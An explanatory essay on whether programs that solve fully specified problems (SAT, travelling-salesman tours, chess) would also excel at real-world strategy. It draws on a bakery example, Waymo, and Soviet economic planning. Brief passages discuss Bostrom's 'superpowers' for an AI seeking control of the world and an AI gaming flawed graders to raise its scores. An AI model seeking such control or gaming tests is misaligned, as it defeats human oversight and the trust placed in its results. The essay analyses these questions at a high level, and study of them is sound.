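# From solved optimization problems to open-world strategy: does solver success carry over?

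## Well-specified problems and what solvers achieve on them

Automated planning and mathematical optimization study how to choose actions by calculation. Since the 1950s, researchers in these fields have built programs that route vans, schedule factories, check circuit designs and play board games, and on many of these tasks the programs now do far better than any person could. In every case, somebody described the whole problem before the program started. Problems in war, diplomacy and business competition do not come fully described. Much that would decide the outcome is unknown or concealed, and other people change what they do once they see a plan unfold. People disagree about how much success on the first kind of problem says about the second, and about whether a machine strategist would be held back by too little power to search through plans or by the difficulty of describing the problem.

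### A delivery round, written out

A bakery uses one van to deliver bread to three cafés, A, B and C. The van leaves at 7:00 with all the bread, visits each café once and returns to the bakery. Unloading time is negligible. Café C must have its bread by 7:30, when it opens. The driving times, equal in both directions, are 10 minutes between the bakery and A, 15 between the bakery and B, 20 between the bakery and C, 12 between A and B, 25 between A and C, and 10 between B and C.

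That paragraph is a specification, a written description of a decision problem that covers the states, the actions, what each action leads to, what the planner observes, who else acts, and what counts as success. Here the state is the time, the van's position and the list of cafés that have their bread. The actions are to drive to a café still waiting or, once all three have bread, to drive home. The driver sees the whole state, and nobody else acts. Success means getting home as early as possible without missing C's deadline.

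The six driving times are the model, the planner's representation of how the world responds to actions. People can write a model, or a program can learn one from data. Search is the computation that finds a good plan once the specification is in hand, and a solver is a program that takes a specification and returns a solution or a plan. For three cafés, pencil and paper will do:

| Order of visits | Arrival at C | Back at the bakery |
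|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7:32 | 7:52 |
| A, C, B | 7:35 | 8:00 |
| B, A, C | 7:52 | 8:12 |
| B, C, A | 7:25 | 8:00 |
| C, A, B | 7:20 | 8:12 |
| C, B, A | 7:20 | 7:52 |

The answer is C, B, A. The reverse order is just as short but reaches C two minutes late. If the six times are right and the description leaves nothing out, the round that is best in the calculation is also best in practice, and the problem is well specified. Listing every order soon becomes impractical as the number of cafés grows. Ten cafés allow 3,628,800 orders, and twenty allow more than two quintillion.

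### Three kinds of solver

A SAT (short for satisfiability) solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For the bakery, one variable might stand for "C comes first" and another for "A comes first", and one clause of the formula would forbid both at once. The solver answers yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether the van can meet the deadline and be home by 7:52, the solver returns values that give the order C, B, A. If the time is changed to 7:51, it returns "no" with a proof. SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) requires every entrant in the main track of the field's yearly contest to write such proofs to a file, which a separate program then checks.

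Most modern solvers guess a value, work out what it forces and, when they reach a contradiction, add a clause that rules out the combination responsible. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh write in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) that these solvers routinely handle real instances from hardware verification, software analysis and planning, often with millions of variables and clauses. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), written by the group behind one of that year's winners, the best sequential solver at the 2026 contest solved 276 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds on each.

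A routing or scheduling solver takes a list of jobs and a table of times or costs, and returns an order of work. The simplest case is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of stops. The record for a road map is a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the input was a table of 3,361,795,003 walking times, one for each pair of bars. The output was a round trip of 15,386,177 seconds, about 178 days, and a proof that no other order is faster by that table. The Concorde program solved a slightly larger problem in 2005 and 2006, with 85,900 points from chip design at Bell Laboratories, according to University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The University of Waterloo's list of records starts in 1954, with 49 cities.

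A game engine takes the rules of a game and a position, and returns a move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at about $10^{47}$, so an engine can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Stockfish, a regular winner of engine championships, searches some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. It once scored positions using handwritten rules, but its developers removed the last of these in 2024 in favour of neural networks. They trained the network in the current release, Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions. They measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over the previous release, which by the standard rating formula means scoring about 56 percent against it.

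AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, needed to look at far fewer positions. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess and almost nothing else. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, which the search uses to decide which lines to explore. The program learns by playing itself. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest, and its estimates towards the results of the games. In the final evaluation, summarized in DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, the program examined 60 thousand positions a second, compared with roughly 60 million for the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 championship. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six.

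### Why worst-case hardness did not stop them

Theory gave reason to expect much less. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, as an editor's letter in Communications of the ACM (2014) recounts. A fast method for every SAT problem would therefore yield fast methods for a very large class of other problems, including many in routing and scheduling. Nobody has found one, and the usual conjecture is that solving time in the worst cases grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

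However, the worst case is the hardest formula of a given size, which hardly anyone needs to solve. Formulas that come from circuits and timetables have structure, and *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011) describes this "hidden structure" as the widely accepted reason why solvers do well. The structure has been difficult to identify. Singh and colleagues review the candidates, such as a small set of key variables whose values make the rest easy, or clusters of variables that mostly interact with one another, and report that none explains all of the solvers' success.

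Their own proposal concerns formulas that a solver can refute piece by piece, carrying only a short summary from each piece to the next. Suppose a formula has $n$ variables and splits into $k$ pieces. Let $w$ measure how interconnected each piece is, and let $c$ be the largest number of clauses in a summary, where each clause depends on at most $s$ clauses of the previous summary. Then a proof exists whose size is of the order of $n \cdot k \cdot c \cdot 3^{w+s}$. The exponent depends on $w$ and $s$ but not on the length of the whole formula, so a very long formula can still be easy. They prove that one family of circuit-checking formulas fits this description, but only for an idealized solver. No such theorem covers most of what solvers do in practice, and nobody can tell from theory alone whether a new kind of problem will be easy.

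Hard cases remain. At the 2026 contest, SAtRes solved 300 problems on 32 processor cores with 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 on 800 cores with 200 seconds per problem. The second setup had five times the processor time and solved one more problem, although some of the extra time surely went to coordinating the cores.

A tour solver reasons about all possible tours at once instead of checking each one. For the Korean bars, the number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. In the bakery example, any round uses two roads at each stop. The two shortest roads at each stop add up to 25 minutes at the bakery, 22 at A, 22 at B and 30 at C, for a total of 99. Adding up the roads used at each stop counts every road twice, once at each end, so no round can take less than 49.5 minutes. The Korean computation started from a similar bound and raised it by adding further rules that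 every tour obeys. When the bound stopped improving, the program split the remaining tours into those that use a certain link and those that do not, and bounded each group separately. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports 2,121 subproblems in that search, which is very few for a problem of this size.

Most users do not need proof that a solution is optimal. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, within a tenth of a percent of the best possible, an hour after he received the table of walking times. A day later he had the best tour, though nobody yet knew that it was the best. The whole computation took three months and about 44 years of processor time, nearly all of it to prove that no shorter tour exists. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point with a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the optimum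 by 2007. Chess engines play almost entirely without proofs. Outside exhaustively solved endgames, a move only has to be better than what the opponent can find.

### What the successes have in common

These programs differ a good deal inside. The problems they solve are alike in five respects.

- The list of actions is closed. AlphaZero's encoding of chess has room for 4,672 moves, and a tour can only go from one listed stop to another.
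- An exact simulator is available. Silver and colleagues supplied "perfect knowledge of the game rules", with which the program could work out the position after any series of moves, recognize the end of a game and score it. (Some later programs, MuZero among them, learn a simulator of their own.)
- Resets are free. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, more than 1,300 a second, and every loss cost it nothing.
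- Scoring is cheap. A finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, the length of a tour is a sum, and checking a proposed answer to a SAT problem takes one pass through the clauses.
- The rules stay put while the solver works. The Korean computation ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Bars no doubt opened and closed in those months, but the table did not change.

A solver's guarantee applies only to the specification. The Korean tour is the shortest according to a table of walking times. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Data* explains that this table assumes the walk between two bars takes equally long in both directions. That assumption is false on a steep street, which does no harm in a mathematical challenge, but the same sort of gap between specification and reality can ruin a plan that somebody has to carry out. An open world is a setting where the specification is partly unknown,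 may change, and may omit actions or events that matter. DeepMind cautioned when it announced AlphaZero's results that systems that master one skill often fail on slightly modified tasks.

### The bakery in an open world

Suppose that the road from the bakery to C crosses a railway line. On some mornings the barrier is down, and the drive takes 35 minutes instead of the 20 in the table. The order C, B, A then reaches C at 7:35, too late, and brings the van home at 8:07. The order B, C, A avoids that road and takes an hour whether or not the barrier is down. If the bakery counts a late delivery as equal to 25 extra minutes of driving, a closed barrier adds the equivalent of 40 minutes to C, B, A. With $p$ as the share of mornings when the barrier is down, C, B, A is the better choice when $52 + 40p < 60$, that is, when $p$ is below one in five. The arithmetic is as easy as before, but the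 table does not contain $p$. Somebody has to watch the crossing to estimate it. If $p$ is near one in five, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about sixty mornings, and the bakery cannot repeat any of them.

Suppose the driving times are exact again, but a second bakery competes for café B's order. Each bakery submits a sealed bid, and the café takes the lower one. The order costs the first bakery £40 to fill, and its owner expects the rival to bid either £50 or £60. A bid of £49 is certain to win and earns £9. A bid of £59 earns £19 if the rival bids £60 and nothing otherwise, so it is the better bid if the chance of a £60 bid is above 9/19, a little under half. Unlike the frequency of a closed barrier, this chance depends on what the rival thinks the first bakery will charge, and a rival who expects £59 will bid £58. Even if the specification lists every possible price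 and cost correctly, the planner still does not know the rival's actual bid, which decides the sale. Poker and Stratego are hard for the same reason, whereas a chess player faces an equally hostile opponent but can see every move.

Customers can upset the plan without concealing anything. Suppose the van used to visit the cafés in the sequence A, B, C and reached café A at 7:10, but under the new plan it gets there at 7:42. The specification treated the three cafés' orders as fixed, which they were under the old timetable. If café A sells mainly to early commuters, it will now cut its order or find another baker. The new timetable will then have made the bakery's sales figures wrong, although they were accurate when the bakery collected them.

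Then one morning the driver goes on strike. The specification has driving times and a deadline but no entry for a day without a driver, so the solver still returns C, B, A and the bread stays in the bakery. The barrier at the crossing was easier to deal with because the owner knew which number was in doubt and could measure it. The owner could ring café C and ask someone there to fetch the bread, but ringing a customer is not on the specification's list of actions. Adding the strike and the call takes a few minutes once the strike has happened. To include them beforehand, the owner would have had to think of them, and of the burst pipe, the contaminated flour and everything else that might stop a delivery.

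## The case for transfer and the case that specification is the bottleneck

The bakery had enough computing power, but its plans failed because of gaps in what its owner knew. Some writers expect better programs to fill such gaps, since programs have already solved many problems that looked intractable. Others think strategy is hard because of these gaps, and that success at chess and routing has done little to fill them.

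The transfer argument is that machine success on hard, specified problems is evidence that machines will succeed at real-world strategy. The specification-bottleneck thesis is that strategic performance is limited far more by how well a situation is modeled than by search power. Both are easier to judge one premise at a time.

### The transfer argument

- T1. The worst-case difficulty of a problem does not stop machines from solving it well in practice.
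- T2. A machine does not have to plan perfectly. It only has to plan better than its opponents.
- T3. Small advantages in single decisions add up to large advantages in the outcome.
- T4. A machine can obtain a model of the real world that is good enough to plan with.
- Conclusion: machines will come to out-plan people in war, politics and business.

T1 and T3 come from the essayist Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Branwen is responding to Ramez Naam and others who think that computational complexity will keep AI weak, and he reconstructs their argument in eight steps. In his reconstruction, most tasks that intelligent agents face belong to difficult classes such as the NP-hard problems. Agents can solve such problems only at small sizes, so the best agent can handle problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards,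 which have small long-term consequences. An AI that became the best agent would therefore change little, as would all AIs together, so the arrival of intelligent machines would matter little in the long run.

Branwen accepts the logic but calls each of the first five steps questionable or false. The hardness proofs concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need exact answers or worst-case guarantees. Programmers often sort with Quicksort rather than merge sort because it is usually faster, even though its worst case is slower. People can also change the task. For example, a warehouse owner can put barcode tags on the floor so that the robots don't have to work out their own location.

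He adds that complexity classes don't account for the actual speed of hardware and code, so one agent can be orders of magnitude faster than another in the same class. This reply is weaker than the rest, because if solving time doubles with every added item, a thousandfold speedup lets a program handle only ten more items. For the hardest problems, the transfer argument has to rely on typical cases and approximate answers.

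T2 comes from the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes. Aaronson points out that robots could defeat humanity without a fast method for solving NP problems. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

For T3, Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak Elo rating was about 2882, with Komodo, probably the top chess engine of 2016, at 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

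$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(2882-3358)/400}} \approx 0.94$$

in a single game. If every game has a winner and the games are independent, Komodo wins a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Carlsen's chances fall from about one in 17 to one in 500.

The independence matters. Suppose there were a one in ten chance that the engine's copy of the rules contained an error that made it lose every game. Longer matches would then raise its chance of winning toward 90 percent, but never past it. This isn't a concern in chess, but in a war, a false assumption about the enemy can spoil every decision that depends on it, so mistakes accumulate as well as advantages.

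The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the conclusion its best-known form. His book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that might matter to an AI seeking control of the world. One is strategizing, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* glosses as achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. The others are intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom defines these powers relative to other agents, so he too compares the machine with its competitors, not with perfection.

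Someone who thinks specification is the bottleneck can accept T1, T2 and T3 almost entirely, because they show that hard search is no barrier to machine strategy but don't provide a model to search in. Branwen himself concludes that complexity classes give little guidance about what humans or AIs can do, and he calls for a detailed analysis connecting better algorithms to economic, military and social results. The transfer argument therefore depends heavily on T4.

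### Winning a different game

The case for the bottleneck can also be set out in premises.

- B1. Search finds the plan that is best according to the model.
- B2. The model of a board game is the game itself. The model of a war or a market omits or misstates things that decide the outcome.
- B3. Neither reasoning nor simulation can supply the missing facts. Somebody has to collect them from the world, at the world's pace.
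- B4. People can use AI tools as well, so a machine strategist has to beat people with good tools.
- Conclusion: a machine gains little strategic advantage from better search alone.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee defends all four in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He is replying to a reader, Isaac King, who argued for something like T4. King thinks the world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, and differs mainly in having many more possible moves. He concludes that a developer could simulate the world and train a neural network on the results, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games.

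Lee agrees that training in simulation works for some physical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and it then solved a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. But a program that wins in a simulated world has solved a different and probably easier problem than the real one. Chess doesn't have this gap, because a game played on a computer is still real chess.

He imagines China's leaders asking an AI for the best way to invade Taiwan. The planners would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons its allies have kept secret, how good morale is on each side, and whether the American public would support intervention. No program can deduce these facts from first principles, and China cannot stage practice invasions to collect them.

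Simulating a rocket does not require predicting how other people will act, but the designers must still decide what to leave out. If they do not know that fuel sloshing in a tank can throw a rocket off course, they may omit it from both the simulator and their calculations. Once they understand the sloshing well enough to simulate the failure, they may be able to avoid it without the simulator.

The Taiwan example strongly supports B3 but supports the conclusion much less strongly. Human generals do not know the enemy's morale either. Missing information will make both the machine and the general plan worse, but the machine may still plan better than the general. To show that missing data would leave the machine with only a small advantage, Lee needs a further reason to think that better reasoning helps little when data are scarce.

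### Waymo since Lee's essay

Lee's main example is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee granted that its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. But unusual traffic sometimes confused them, they had trouble following directions from police officers, and they did not carry passengers on freeways. An accurate simulation of an officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's brain. Lee concluded that thousands of simulated lifetimes of practice had not made the software a superhuman driver.

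On crashes, that conclusion now looks too pessimistic. Through June 2026, by Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries. The human benchmark excludes freeways. An independent estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68 percent fewer crashes of the sort that people report to the police. It was based on only 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

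The weaknesses Lee named have persisted, though his verdict has held up less well. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and resumed in July. On November 11, after three cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, California barred the robotaxis from its freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its American markets.

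Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that the police car was carrying out a rolling roadblock, in which an officer weaves across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first came across it on a California freeway. Confused, he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo also recalled its software the same month over intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand.

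An earlier fault is even better evidence that specification is the bottleneck. Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the company's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Better search would not have helped, because the fault lay in how the software weighed one requirement against another. The fault was also hard to remove. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo updated the software in November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

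Waymo has also improved its simulator in a way that Lee did not consider. The new simulator, announced in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026), is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. It can generate camera and laser-sensor readings for a tornado or an elephant, even if the fleet has never encountered either. This weakens B3 a little, since data gathered by other people for other purposes can fill some of the gaps, but the data is still needed. Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no test of how closely a simulated elephant behaves like a real one. Engineers can also set the behaviour of other road users, so they can simulate a rolling roadblock, but someone has to think of that scenario first.

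Nobody can tell from crash rates how much of the improvement came from simulation and how much from driving more than ten times as many real miles. Either way, Waymo's cars repeat the task many thousands of times a day and most of their mistakes do little harm, an advantage no strategist has. If the cars still struggle with police officers under those conditions, a strategist's model of a foreign government's behaviour will be worse.

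### Can reasoning replace data?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes B3 further. He argues that an AI company that had automated its own research, with each generation of models designing the next inside a data centre, would not soon produce superhuman ability in every field. For most tasks, he argues, the relevant examples do not exist, so the usual reply that better models will learn more from each example does not help. Programming is an exception because the written code is the work itself. For negotiation or running a company, the written record is mostly description and advice, and learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

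Reed thinks simulation does not help, partly because a program needs some way to tell whether it has improved. On one well-known programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept. An AI that improved itself against such tests could raise its scores without becoming more useful. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed also argues, following Friedrich Hayek, that some of the data exist only once people in a market respond to an offer.

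An obvious objection is that the machine does not have to know everything before it is deployed, because it could learn quickly on the job, as people do. Reed replies that researchers need a varied set of real problems to develop such a learning method, or even to compare two candidates. But Reed is guessing how varied the problems must be, and a company already has many games, programs and scientific datasets it could use.

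Reed himself calls part of his case a guess, and "zero" is surely too strong for most kinds of strategy, given how much people have recorded about past wars, elections and companies. His board-game example also shows less than he intends. He spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play, and his plan is useless within minutes, but the opponents who beat him face the same uncertainty.

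Reed thinks superintelligence is possible. He expects it to come through the slow and expensive use of AI across the economy, which would generate the missing data. His argument concerns how fast and by what route machine strategists could arrive, and it sets no limit on how good they could eventually become.

### Advisers and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, offer a reason of the sort that Lee needs. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI with long-term goals and superhuman cognitive skills. Its competitors will be people who have AI engineers and advisers of their own, so the comparison that matters is between a firm with a human chief executive and AI staff, and a firm run entirely by AI. (In an introduction for the LessWrong forum, Barak and Edelman note that the views are closer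 to Barak's than to Edelman's.)

Barak and Edelman contrast two roles for AI. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling at a loss this year to gain market share, and explains it in terms that people can check. An AI chief executive picks a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company follows it to the end, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a board of directors would follow one blindly.

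Their main reason is that skill at processing information helps less as the horizon lengthens. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but at a long enough range neither does better than the seasonal average. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

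Unpredictability is a different problem from a poor specification. Even if the equations in such a forecast were exactly right and complete, the forecast would still fail after a few weeks. A planner can improve a poor specification by finding the missing action or measuring the doubtful number, but when the world is unpredictable, better descriptions and better search can both help only so much. Barak and Edelman therefore support the bottleneck thesis's claim that more search brings little, but not its claim that a better model would bring much.

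Unpredictability also weakens T3 less than it seems to. Branwen's small advantages arise in a series of decisions, each of which may require looking only a short way ahead. A company that makes slightly better decisions every week can be far ahead after ten years without a ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman's argument against elaborate long-range plans leaves this kind of advantage largely intact.

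Barak and Edelman also point out that a program that learns by trial and error may receive its reward only after a long series of actions. If each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. AlphaZero could return to any position and try again, which nobody can do in business or war. Their claim that this kind of learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is out of date. Reed describes purpose-built practice tasks for it as a major source of recent progress, although he says each one takes an engineer about a week and fixes a single weakness.

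### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish army's test results for young men, sorted by the profession they later entered, as evidence that long-range decisions depend less on cognitive skill.

| Profession | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
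| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on this kind of skill, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. Even the heads of the largest firms score well below that, although they earn about three times as much as doctors.

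But chief executives of larger firms have higher scores, the opposite of what one would expect if skill mattered less when decisions involved more people. The table also shows only who becomes an executive, without measuring how well they do the job. Medical schools select for the ability these tests measure, while executives also reach the top through ambition, charm, family and luck. Suppose boards chose people on the sum of nine unrelated and equally important traits, one of them the test score. Someone three standard deviations above average on the sum would, on average, be only one standard deviation above average on each trait. Cognitive skill could therefore have a large effect on executives' results even if their scores are modest. Measuring that effect would require comparing the companies of high-scoring and low-scoring executives.

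Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this. They admit that firms might do better with cleverer executives, but find it implausible that companies would pay executives so much and choose them so badly. Yet they also observe that people disagree, even in hindsight, about how good a chief executive was, citing Jack Welch of General Electric. If boards cannot tell who succeeded, they will be slow to learn which traits bring success.

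The scores also cover a narrow range of ability. Branwen notes that people differ little in absolute terms, with spans of only three to seven digits when they repeat numbers backwards. Even with perfect data on Swedish executives, we could learn what an extra standard deviation is worth among humans but infer almost nothing about a planner that could read every contract a company had ever signed and consider thousands of alternatives in a few hours.

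### Three versions of the thesis

People who call specification the bottleneck may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

One version of the bottleneck claim is that specification is the harder part of planning today. The Waymo school bus and bakery examples support it. Someone who believes in transfer can agree and still expect machines to take over describing problems as well as searching for solutions.

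Lee and Reed hold the missing-data version of the bottleneck argument, that no amount of reasoning can replace missing data. This is plainly true when the missing fact is a rival's sealed bid or a secret weapon. But a planner that reasons better can get more out of the existing data and choose which data to collect next, so the disagreement is about how much data a good planner needs. Even if the shortage is severe, it would hold back human planners too.

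The shrinking-edge version is that a superhuman planner's advantage over people with good tools gets smaller as the world becomes more open. Barak and Edelman come closest to holding it, and it is the only version that directly challenges Bostrom's idea of a strategizing superpower. Chess is a difficulty for this version. Barak and Edelman recall that teams of a person and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but Branwen reports that by 2018 adding a person no longer helped, even in Go. Having the best tools did not keep people competitive in those games, so the shrinking-edge version holds only if something about open worlds, such as unpredictability or missing data, makes human judgement useful again.

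People have also drawn opposite conclusions from chess about how much of an advantage superior intelligence gives. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes the case that the advantage is modest, since AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts, mostly confirmed human opening theory, and would probably lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. (The last claim is an extrapolation from ratings, not a result.) A commenter replied that people can draw with a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, have no chance against the best chess programs, and find the best Go programs stranger still, so the advantage seems to grow with the richness of the game. The trend is suggestive, but all three games have complete rules and no hidden information. It shows what happens as the number of possible strategies grows, but not what happens when the specification is incomplete,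 as it is in an open world.

The notions in the table below each test a particular part of the two arguments.

| Notion | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Search cost and specification cost | The harder-part version: which of the two takes more of planners' time and money |
| Model error | B1: how much a plan loses when the model is wrong |
| Learned models | T4 and B3: whether a program can build its own model, and from how much data |
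| Hidden information | B2: whether search still works when an opponent conceals the deciding facts |
| Adaptive opponents | T2 and T3: whether an advantage survives once others respond to it |
| The Lucas critique | T4: whether data collected under one policy remain a guide after the policy changes |
| Reflexive forecasts | T4: whether a model stays accurate once people act on its forecasts |
| Unforeseen events | B2: what a planner can do about events and actions missing from the model |
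| Planning without a full model | T3 and the shrinking-edge version: whether short plans, replanning and control give an advantage where long-range prediction fails |

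## Search cost and specification cost in real planning

To find out which of the two holds a planner back, one can vary them separately. Keep the model as it is, add computing power or a better search program, and measure how much the result improves in practice. Then go back to the original search, improve the model instead, and measure again. If $V(m,c)$ is the real outcome of planning with model $m$ and search power $c$, the comparison is between

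$$V(m,c')-V(m,c) \quad \text{and} \quad V(m',c)-V(m,c),$$

where $c'$ is more search power and $m'$ is a better model that costs about the same to obtain. The outcome has to be what happens in the world, because extra search makes a plan look better by the model's own standard even when the model is wrong.

Suppose that the crossing barrier on the bakery's road to café C is down on half of all mornings and the owner doesn't know. The solver picks C, B, A, which averages 72 minutes once late deliveries are counted. A faster computer would save nothing, since it would pick the same round from the six possible. An owner who had watched the crossing would pick B, C, A, which averages 60 minutes, so a better model saves 12. With twenty cafés, a perfect table of driving times and only a pencil, the owner would gain from better search but not from a better model. The test's result therefore applies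 to one planner at one moment, and it can change as computers get faster or data get cheaper. Search and specification also overlap a little, since computing power can help build the model, as when a language model turns a plain description into equations.

### A plan for the Soviet economy

Economists were in effect already arguing about this test in the 1930s, when Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, agreed that the remaining problem is "purely one of logic" for someone with all the relevant information, a settled system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, but objected that nobody ever has all of these.

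The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich supplied the logic. His method, linear programming, finds the most valuable mix of outputs that a given stock of resources allows, provided that each output uses resources in fixed proportions. The planner chooses outputs $y$ to

$$\text{maximize } v \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Cy \le x,$$

where $v$ lists the value of a unit of each output, $x$ lists the available resources, and $C$ records how much of each resource a unit of each output uses. Suppose the bakery has 60 kilos of flour and 14 hours of oven time a day. A batch of bread takes 6 kilos and one hour and is worth £30. A batch of cakes takes 2 kilos and one hour and is worth £20. The best plan is 8 batches of bread and 6 of cakes, worth £360. The method also puts a price on each resource, known as its shadow price. Another hour of oven time would add £15 to the value of the plan,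 and another kilo of flour would add £2.50.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out what this calculation would cost for an entire country. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, begins by granting the planners perfect data and an agreed objective, so that only search is left. With $n$ quantities to choose, $m$ constraints and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, the best general guarantee for a linear programming method is a number of steps proportional to

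$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

If the constraints grow in proportion to the quantities, this is roughly $n^{3.5}$, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi assumed, in the planners' favor, that it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, it has 12 billion variables. Solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, so a single plan would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

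Shalizi considers several ways to make the planning problem easier. Accepting a less accurate plan saves very little computing time, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the tolerated error. Calculating just the best prices, and leaving firms to decide what to make, is no easier by any known method. Splitting the economy into independent parts would save a great deal of time, but the parts aren't independent, because they all draw on the same limited supply of labour. Fixed costs make the problem harder, because there is no efficient general method for problems that include them. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a minimum cost however little it carries.

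The thousand years is a worst-case figure, and problems with structure are often far easier. The only structure Shalizi discusses at length is division into independent parts. The Korean bar tour, like a national plan, does not divide that way, but a computer still solved it exactly. Hardware has also been improving. If speeds kept doubling at the rate he assumes, about 35 times in fifty years, his one-second machine would have arrived around 2022. By about 2036, a national plan would take a year to compute, so it would be a year out of date when finished.

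Even with these discounts, the estimate counts against the thesis that specification is the bottleneck, because Soviet planners would have lacked the computing power to solve even a perfect model of their economy.

### Where the objective comes from

Shalizi's other difficulty concerns $v$, the list of values. The bakery's owner can read these values off the price list. Soviet planners set the prices themselves, so they could not use prices to find out what was worth making. The best plan depends on the values. If a batch of cakes is worth less than £10, the bakery should bake only bread, and if it is worth more than £30, only cakes. The solver finds the best plan for whichever value it is given, but it cannot determine which value is right.

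Kantorovich avoided setting a separate value for each good by asking for as much as possible of a "given assortment", say three diapers for every towel, but somebody still has to choose the ratios. Assigning one value every second, day and night, for 12 billion combinations of product and place would take a planner about 380 years, which is fairly close to the time Shalizi allows for the computation.

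Dividing the work among many officials would make it faster, but it isn't clear whose preferences they should use. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which takes just as many judgements about what matters. People also misjudge what they will want, so even a plan that everyone voted for would need correcting once goods pile up in the shops.

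A planner can handle random errors in the other inputs by optimizing for the average case. But factory managers lie about what they can produce, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for that.

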